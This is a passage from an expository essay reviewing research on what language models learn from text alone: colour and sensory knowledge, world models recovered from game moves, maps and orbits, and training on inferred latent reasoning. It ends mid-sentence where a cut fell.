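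The original researchers were not persuaded that blind people learn this way. In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the model on every feature, and that the model made mistakes people never make, such as giving goldfish feathers. But they accepted that language is probably a key source of what blind people know about appearance, including which animals belong to which kind. The two sides mainly disagree about how much reasoning a learner has to add. A model based on simple word statistics does no explicit reasoning, so its results probably underestimate how much a better learner could get from the same text.

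### What people do not bother to write

Another possible explanation for the poor results on colour is that people tend to mention an animal's colour when it is unusual, as with a white elephant. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the colours that speakers gave to the same 30 animals. For 23 of the animals, the most common colour was not the typical one, and only 25% of all the colour descriptions were typical.

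People tend to leave out what their audience can see or already knows, so how often they mention something is a poor guide to how often it is true. This is called reporting bias. A language model that gives "white" a high probability before "elephant" may be predicting English usage correctly, even though very few elephants are white.

Language models can learn some obvious facts from text even though people often leave them unstated. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, note that smaller models sometimes name uncommon colours, such as green for bananas, apparently because people mention them more often. GPT-4, however, gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, a kind of salamander. Some writers state the obvious, including those who write encyclopedias and children's books, and a capable model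 can learn that an encyclopedia is a better guide to elephants than a joke is. But the staff of a ministry may all know whose objections they can safely ignore and never write it down.

### What models recover

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for the arrangement of colours inside three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These models were trained to fill in hidden words or spot replaced ones, which differs slightly from predicting the next token, but they were not trained on images, human ratings or outcomes. The researchers took the 18 most common colour words from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They gave each word a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They then checked whether words that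 were close together in a model were also close together in CIELAB.

Their measure, Kendall's τ, reached 0.26 for BERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa in each model's best layer. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.26 means that, for two randomly chosen pairs of colours, BERT and the colour space agree on which pair is more alike about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match was loose, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was not an accident.

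In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a formula that converted a model's numbers for colour words into positions in the colour space. It explained about three quarters of the variation in colour, beyond what it could explain after shuffling. Counts of which words occur together did almost as well, at 70% to 72%. The text supplied much of the arrangement of colours, but the formula had to learn from outside colour measurements to connect that arrangement to actual colours.

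Hauptman and colleagues tested a more capable model, GPT-4, alongside 19 blind and 59 sighted people. They asked them all to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects included fairy tale books, which are colourful because children like colour, and instruction manuals, which have no such reason to be colourful. Blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 on average with those of both blind and sighted people. Like the participants, GPT-4 gave more colours to objects for which colour served a purpose, and by a similar margin. The researchers describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but OpenAI has published few details of its training, and other researchers class GPT-4 as a model that also learned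 from images.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with those of thousands of people, using 18 scales. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five measured how much they use a particular part of the body. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text without images, though GPT-3.5 had also been trained on human ratings of its answers. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from images too. For each model, the researchers counted the scales on which they found no evidence that it agreed with people less than one person agreed with another.

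| Model | Images in training | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at above 0.90 for pleasantness, but at only 0.38 for the use of the feet and legs and 0.27 for sight. GPT-4 reached 0.76 for sight, and it improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. This suggests that training on images helped, but GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Gemini was also trained on images and still fell short on every sense.

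A model can score low on these scales and still get everyday facts right. GPT-3.5 could correctly state that footballers kick the ball, but it was much worse at estimating how strongly the average person associates thousands of words with the feet. People seldom put the strength of these associations into words, and a strategist usually doesn't need to know it.

The agreement on general qualities may also be narrower than it looks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models by having them list properties of abstract concepts instead of rating them. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while people's answers correlated with each other above 0.9. Training on text alone cannot fully explain this gap, because the 21 included leading models, whose training involved much more than text prediction. The paper also reports internal features related to the senses, feelings and social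 life in Google's Gemma models, so a model may contain such information and still leave it out when asked for a list.

### Learning to see after learning to read

Knowledge of the visual world gained from text should help a model once it gets images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested this by training models only on text, using different kinds of text for different models. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, the network that handles pictures, and trained the combined system on a million captioned images, followed by 3.5 million examples of questions and instructions, about 2 million of which included images. In the main comparisons, every model had the same encoder and image training, so differences in the results came from the text.

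Code, mathematics and academic writing helped most. Performance on visual tests kept improving until text with a lot of reasoning made up about 75% of the mixture. Small amounts of text describing how things look also helped, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture tested had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, and averaged 32.7% on 16 visual tests. A mixture with 50% reasoning text and 5% visual description scored 30.7%. These differences are small, and every run used the same random seed, so some of them could be due to chance.

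Reasoning about pictures and perceiving what is in them seem to be largely separate abilities. Scores on tests that depend on reasoning, such as science questions and spatial puzzles, improved with more reasoning text in training, whichever of three vision encoders the model used. Scores on tests that depend on perception, such as reading the text in an image, varied more with the encoder and fell most when Han and colleagues removed the image examples that taught perception. Training on text therefore appears to improve a model's reasoning about images more than its perception of them. Reasoning is the more useful of the two for strategy, as long as someone else can describe what is there.

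### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that text leaves out far too much. In 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he compared the data that a language model learns from with what a child sees. He put the model's training text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second:

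16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times as much as the model gets. In later talks he lowered his figure for the optic nerves to about 2 million bytes a second and raised the one for text to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. By these figures, a child takes in about as much data through the eyes in four years as the model gets from text.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build AI around world models. A world model is an internal representation of a situation and its rules that a system uses to predict what happens next. LeCun's systems are meant to learn world models from video and other sensor data. In 2026 he still argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence.

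The calculation is weak because it counts raw bits. If X is the data and Y is what someone wants to know, the useful quantity is the mutual information I(X; Y), the amount by which X reduces uncertainty about Y. It cannot exceed the information in X and is often a tiny fraction of it. A viewer may learn less from an hour of video of a parked car, which takes up billions of bytes, than from the sentence "the brakes have failed". Text is also usefully selective, since one line in an atlas can sum up months of surveying. LeCun's own designs account for the difference between bits and useful information by predicting a compressed description of what comes next and leaving out details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

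LeCun replies that redundancy is an advantage. A system that learns by predicting some parts of its data from others can discover structure only if the parts are related, and successive video frames are closely related. This is a good argument for using video to learn how objects fall, bend and collide, which people rarely describe in detail, but a much weaker one for using it to learn about debts, alliances or motives, which a camera cannot record directly.

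Another difficulty for LeCun's calculation is that blind children grow up to be as intelligent as other people despite receiving little or no visual information, so intelligence cannot require the data he counted. But blind children do get a great deal of information through touch, hearing and movement, which a text-only model also lacks.

Philosophers have long asked whether thought needs the senses. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces one answer to Aristotle, who claimed it is impossible to think without mental images. David Chalmers argued against this kind of view in his 2023 essay *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He imagined a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything. It would not know what red looks like, but it could still think about mathematics or its own existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's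 lack of senses does not by itself prove that it cannot think. Chalmers's argument leaves open how much a pure thinker could learn about the physical world, which depends on what its text contains.

### Instructions and practical skill

Human readers often find that written instructions are not enough. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None of them managed it from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The length of an electrical lead mattered, but some builders had not mentioned it because they did not know it was important. Tacit knowledge of this sort can be written down once someone notices it. Balancing on a bicycle is different, because a learner needs the corrections that come from wobbling and can get them only by trying to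 ride.

In a more recent experiment, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from language models or with only the internet. On the primary endpoint, the main measure of success, 5.2% of those with language models succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6% of those without (about five). The trial found no sign of a benefit, but these numbers are too small to rule one out. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

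The laboratory trial tested how well text instructs people using mid-2025 models. It did not measure the models' knowledge, and the models were trained on much more than text. A beginner taking directions from a surgeon over the telephone might do no better. The low success rate in both groups fits Polanyi's view that some skills are hard to put into words, but the novices may also have had too little time to practise, or not known what to ask.

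A strategist could hire people who already have the skills. It would then need to know how often skilled people fail and how long their work actually takes. These are facts rather than skills, but reporting bias distorts the record of them too, since published methods mostly describe the attempts that worked.

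## Whether sequence models recover the situation behind the sequence

The written record of a chess game lists the moves but not the resulting positions, which a player has to know to choose the next move. Researchers have mostly tested whether models trained only on sequences reconstruct the situation behind them by using games, maps and planets, where the right answer is known.

### What counts as a world model

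People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together among the things it has described. An exact definition needs two parts:

- The state, φ(x), is a summary of a sequence x that keeps everything about the past that affects what can happen next. Two orders of moves that lead to the same Othello board, with the same player to move, have the same state.
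- The transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

In much of the research on games, "world model" means a representation of the state alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also requires the transition rule, because planning depends on it. A system might represent where every piece stands without being able to predict what a move would do.

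A collection of rules of thumb can predict very well without either part. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns until it is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no count of the discs makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers prove that a model that predicts the legal moves correctly in every possible position has recovered the game completely. A model that is nearly always right may not have recovered it, because its few errors may occur in exactly the positions where the state matters.

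Three tests can distinguish a world model from rules of thumb. Researchers can try to decode the state from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Successful decoding is weak evidence by itself, since the network may contain information it never uses. Researchers can also change the activations to represent a different state and check whether the output changes to match. Finally, they can test the model in situations unlike its training data, where rules of thumb should fail.

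### A board rebuilt from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. This was text prediction with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The network was not shown the rules or the board, or told that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

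Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that start with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers looked for the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the network's best layer. A flexible probe might work out some of the board by itself, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

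Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this board to predict moves. Partway through its computation, they adjusted its activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the legal moves for these boards by copying games that reached them.

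The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. This is economical, because the rules are then identical on every turn. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. To change a square, the researchers only had to add a multiple of the probe's direction p to the activations x:

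x′ = x + αp

This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so its internal board did not fully explain its predictions. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has shortcuts for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so one network can contain both a world model and rules of thumb.

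More recent work supports the basic finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them recovered the layout of the board. Any model that kept what it had learned from ordinary text may already have contained some information about Othello, so its result is weaker evidence about what models can learn from move lists alone.

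### Chess positions and the strength of the players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on 16 million chess games that people had played online. Unlike random games, these had players with aims and weaknesses. The network read each game one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character. The larger of two versions made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe correctly identified what was on a square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% when applied to an untrained network.

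When Karvonen erased a piece from the network's internal representation of the board but left the written moves unchanged, 92% of its next moves were legal on the new board. Without the edit, only about 41% were legal on that board, and the illegal moves typically used the piece missing from it.

The activations also contained an estimate of how good the players were. A probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale of chess strength with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Nobody had given the network the ratings. Estimating skill helps predict moves because strong and weak players make different moves in the same position.

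Karvonen made the network play better by adding a "high skill" direction to its activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that a random opening resembles weak players' games, so the network predicts more weak moves. The result shows that text prediction can leave a model playing below its own ability, though it does not show the network outplaying the people whose games it was trained on.

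### Facts that no document states

People rarely set out facts about the world as neatly as the moves of a game. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could piece together a fact from hints in separate documents. They took GPT-3.5, a chatbot already trained on ordinary text and human ratings, and trained it further on statements of facts such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. No document identified City 50337 as Paris.

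Distances to known cities are enough, in principle, to locate a hidden one. One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third rules one of them out. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not simply name a nearby city. They trained each of ten models on about 5,000 statements per city for five hidden cities. The models correctly identified the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also often pick the city's typical food.

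In another task, the models were trained on single flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so no single document contained more than a tiny part of the evidence. Even so, the probabilities that the models gave for the two biases were enough to identify which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

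The ability was unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated mathematical functions and did poorly when they had to work out that two unnamed functions had produced the data. They also depended on earlier training, since identifying Paris from distances requires already knowing where cities are. The special documents repeated the same kind of hint thousands of times, whereas ordinary text mixes a few hints with much irrelevant material. Even so, a model may still be able to infer a fact that every document leaves out.

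### Good directions without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues trained three networks to predict the next token in turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on where taxi passengers began and ended their trips. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated changes in travel conditions, and the third from random walks.

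All three networks had learned the city by the usual tests. Nearly every next turn they gave was possible, and a probe could identify the current intersection in 91% to 99% of examples. When given pairs of places it had not seen together, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time.

The stricter tests are based on the definition of a state. After two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same directions should be possible. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%, so small mistakes could lower the score.

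The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's directions. The map from the network trained on random walks had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional mistakes could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

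Then they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% per turn | 50% per turn | 75% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest under changing travel costs | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
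| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn should disturb about a third of them. Roughly that many failed, which suggests a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The network trained on random walks did far better, though its map was also incoherent. It had the most data, but size alone doesn't explain this well. The network trained on routes with changing road weights was as large as the one trained on plain shortest routes and had 14 times as much text, but it did worse.

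Random walks include places and turns that a sensible driver would avoid. Random data also helped in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on the network trained on random games, it kept playing legally, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Purposeful play can be enough if there is a lot of it. Karvonen's chess model recovered the board from human games, but it trained on about 120 times as many games as the largest source of championship Othello games contains. Most writing about strategy resembles the shortest routes, because it describes what competent people did far more often than the foolish or strange things they could have done.

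### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits would also recover the force behind them. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

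They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet, which follows

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, this should have been easy. Its predictions were poor. The researchers next used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different nonsensical laws, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law all five times.

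The five formulas do not prove that the network had five laws of gravity, because the program will fit some formula even to confused predictions. Another difficulty is that a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two force values from each test orbit, so that only the distance was left to vary, but the network still failed.

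They also found that an Othello network can learn a good deal about the board without relying on it for every new problem, which is one reason it can look better on one test than another. They trained the networks further on 100 examples at a time, with arbitrary labels that depended only on the board, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board got the same label. The standard network did no better than one without the original training on game moves. Networks often treated different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, which is the part of the state that text prediction rewards most directly. The original training did help on other tasks. After further training to tell which colour had more discs, the standard network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without the original training.

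The failure with gravity depended on the design of the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Before training, two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as "cat" and "treaty". Even after training, the best linear estimate of position from these tokens explained only 86% of the variation, which is too crude for calculating a force that depends on the square of the distance.

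Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, they report, it developed a representation of Newton's force. A short memory helps because, over a small interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

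where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. Two positions are enough to predict the next one, but only for a network that has worked out the last term, the effect of gravity. With a long record, it can continue the ellipse instead. So prediction can lead to the underlying law, but it helps to remove the easier ways of predicting. Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and nobody has an equally simple test for a model of politics or war.

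### What capable agents must contain

Working backwards from success gives a stronger guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must contain a model of its environment. Their method is to offer the agent choices between two goals that it cannot both achieve. Its choice indicates which it is more likely to achieve, and enough such choices reveal the probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

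√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. For a result with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore be badly wrong about rare events.

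The theorem applies only to agents that succeed at such goals, however they learned, and it does not show that text prediction will produce one. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover a world model from the choices of an agent good only at getting immediate results. Their main proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the transition probabilities never change. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the first assumption.

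### Opponents who adapt

Text prediction can produce a representation of the hidden state, and networks sometimes use it to choose their output. But accurate prediction does not guarantee a model that still works when circumstances change, and an intelligent opponent will try to change them. If b is the opponent's reply to an action a, the transition rule becomes

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

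where π is the opponent's way of choosing replies and T says what happens once both sides have acted. A model trained on past conflicts may predict well because it has learned how opponents usually reply. Once an opponent notices this and changes π, those predictions are out of date. A planner that knows T can consider every possible reply, including ones that nobody has tried, and prepare for the worst. Chess programs do this, and the rules of chess give them T exactly.

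Outside games, a model trained only on text would have to infer T from what people wrote, and an opponent can look for errors in what it inferred. The taxi experiments included a mild version of this, in which the detours were the legal turns that the network considered least likely. At the highest detour rate, the network trained on random walks completed 51% of its routes with these detours and 74% with random ones. Human planners have the same weakness. In May 1940 German tanks attacked through the Ardennes, where French commanders did not expect a large armoured force to advance quickly.

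## Whether the reasoning behind a text can be inferred from it

The moves of a chess game determine the position, so researchers can check whether a network has recovered it. But a text seldom determines the reasoning behind it, because different lines of thought can lead to the same sentence. Usually nobody has a record of the one the author followed. This unwritten thinking is known as latent reasoning.

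### Two routes to one answer

Someone asked to find the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35 writes only "324". They may have used algebra. The difference between n² and (n + 1)² is 2n + 1, so 2n + 1 = 35, n = 17 and the larger square is 18² = 324. They may also have gone through the squares in turn, 1, 4, 9 and so on, until they reached 289 and 324.

Bayes' rule shows how little the answer reveals about the route:

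P(algebra | 324) / P(trial | 324) = [P(algebra) / P(trial)] × [P(324 | algebra) / P(324 | trial)]

If both methods always lead to 324, the last factor is 1 and the answer leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who knows that seven in ten people use algebra should still put the chance that this person used it at 70% after seeing the answer. A wrong answer can be better evidence of the method. For example, someone who answers "18" has probably found n + 1 by algebra and forgotten to square it, a mistake that is less likely when reading down a list of squares.

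Either route is enough for learning to solve such problems, but predicting this author depends on which one the author used. If the squares differ by 2,001 instead, an author who uses algebra finds 1,001² as quickly as before, while one who tries squares in turn needs about a thousand steps. Similarly, a planner can learn from an old campaign by finding any good reason for each move, but predicting the same commander's next move may require knowing the commander's actual reasons.

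### Training on inferred thoughts

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a written text X as the compressed result of thoughts Z. The probability of a person having certain thoughts and then writing a certain text is

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)

To infer the thoughts Z, the model works backwards from the text X, and a second distribution, q(Z | X), describes its guesses. The thoughts and the text are both ordinary prose, so one network can learn both distributions by predicting text.

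The method cuts each document into chunks of about eight sentences. A language model reads each chunk and the passage before it, then writes out background knowledge and reasoning steps that the chunk leaves out. In training, these thoughts go before the chunk about half the time, which teaches the network to think before writing. Otherwise they go after it, which teaches the network to infer thoughts from text.

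Ruan and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained it further on 480 million tokens of web pages with a lot of mathematics, and compared the result with several alternatives. The table gives scores on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

| Material for further training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
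| Fresh pages, about 17 times as much text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The inferred thoughts helped more than a much larger amount of human writing. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the thoughts and the paraphrases, and it is a far stronger model than TinyLlama, with training that went well beyond text prediction. TinyLlama was therefore learning partly from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, so the 25.4% does not measure what the original pages contain.

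Another of the paper's comparisons separates the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of pairing them with the right text. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks, TinyLlama still scored 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K. It kept about 85% of the improvement over training on repeated pages on MATH, and about half on GSM8K. The researchers stress the improvement that was lost, which does show that the pairing helps. But on MATH, TinyLlama seems to have gained mostly from training on clear explanations, whether or not they explained the text beside them.

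### A model that learns from its own guesses

A stronger teacher limits the method, since a model at the frontier has nobody better to learn from. Ruan and colleagues therefore had TinyLlama improve on its own thoughts in a loop:

1. The model first trains on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini, to learn what a thought should look like.
2. It then reads a separate 1.92 billion tokens and writes four candidate thoughts for each chunk.
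3. Each candidate gets the weight w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), and a program picks one at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
4. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trains on the text with the chosen thoughts, and the loop returns to step 2 with this new model.

The weights correct a bias in the model's guesses. Suppose the model's p(Z, X) is the same for two explanations, but the model writes the first three times as often when explaining the text. The second then gets three times the weight, which cancels the difference. With more candidates, the distribution of the chosen explanation gets closer to the model's own p(Z | X). That is still only the model's estimate of how people think, and the loop never compares it with anyone's actual thoughts.

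Scores on MATH rose over the first three rounds and then levelled off, though they also rose in the fourth round when the model was trained on MATH problems before the test. The model also did better than copies trained on the same pages without thoughts, including one trained on as many tokens in total, although that comparison left out the computing power used to write the thoughts. On GSM8K, scores without extra training on the test's problems fell from round to round but stayed above those of the copies trained without thoughts. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at reading ordinary language.

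This is better evidence about text than the 25.4% figure, because the model generated the thoughts itself after the first step. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied the initial examples, and the experiment covered only one small model and mostly mathematical text.

A model can learn from thoughts it generates about a text because they can make information usable, even though they contain no fact that was missing from both the text and the model. Writing out 2n + 1 = 35, for example, adds no information to the problem about squares but makes the solution easier to find. Similarly, if a general's dispatches give the size of an army and the weight of its flour, a model can work out that the army will soon run short of food.

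### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Other researchers reward a model directly for thoughts that help it predict human writing. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before guessing how a passage continues. The model makes eight attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if its guess matches the actual text and 0 otherwise. As in ordinary text prediction, the right answer comes from the passage itself.

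They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained heavily on outcomes. The passages came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Thinking first hurt the original model, which got 20.4% of the hardest tokens right when it answered at once but only 1.4% when it had to reason first. The new model did modestly better than the original's best result, getting 23.8% right after thinking. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, also rose modestly, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

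A reward of 1 or 0 ignores thoughts that help a little. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward a thought c by how much it raises the probability of the actual next token x:

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that is not given the thought. The reward is 2 bits if the thought raises the probability from 10% to 40%, and −2 bits if it lowers the probability from 40% to 10%. Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss, so the model is still learning to predict text, but it generates a thought first.

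Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on academic papers, textbooks and web pages. It then averaged 36.0% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9% after ordinary text prediction on the same tokens. Most of the difference was in science, where the scores were 39.7% and 32.0%. Part of that gap arose because ordinary training lowered the science score from 34.5%. The mathematics scores were closer, at 31.7% and 30.8%. After both versions received the same further training on worked solutions and checked answers, they averaged 42.5% and 39.9% overall.

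A 12-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. But its lead over the original model in science shrank from about 23 points to under 6 after both had the same further training, so later training could also supply much of the early gain.

These methods lie between text prediction and outcome training. The model learns from its own attempts, but each attempt is scored against what a person wrote next, so the information still comes from text. The results are therefore more relevant to the value of the written record than success with a proof checker would be. The reward also shares the weakness Kosoy described in text prediction, because a thought that leads to a common mistake can score higher than one that leads to the truth.

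These experiments and the TinyLlama results weaken one premise of Yudkowsky's argument. Even if nobody can put the processes behind human words into a dataset, a model may be able to develop other processes that serve the same purpose. The experiments show this on a small scale, mostly in mathematics and science. They fit Christiano's reply about learning to think by predicting people. They also fit Yudkowsky's own exception, because a model that reasons in whatever way predicts best is no longer simply copying human thought.

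### A hidden variable that does nothing

Better prediction does not show that a model has found the real reasoning behind a text. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, July 2026) examines this difficulty in a simpler setting, where the aim is to sort a model's own solutions by the strategy each one uses.

The original model gives a worked solution y to a problem x with probability p(y | x). Altabaa and Lafferty add a hidden variable z that should represent the strategy. One part of the new model, r(z | x), chooses a strategy and another, g(y | x, z), writes the solution. Together they should produce the same solutions as before:

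∫ r(z | x) · g(y | x, z) dz = p(y | x)

The easiest way to satisfy this equation is to set g(y | x, z) = p(y | x) for every z. The outputs then match perfectly, but the hidden variable has no effect on them. Training tends to reach this solution because g starts as a copy of the original model.

The standard training objective does not discourage this. In simplified form, Altabaa and Lafferty show that it equals

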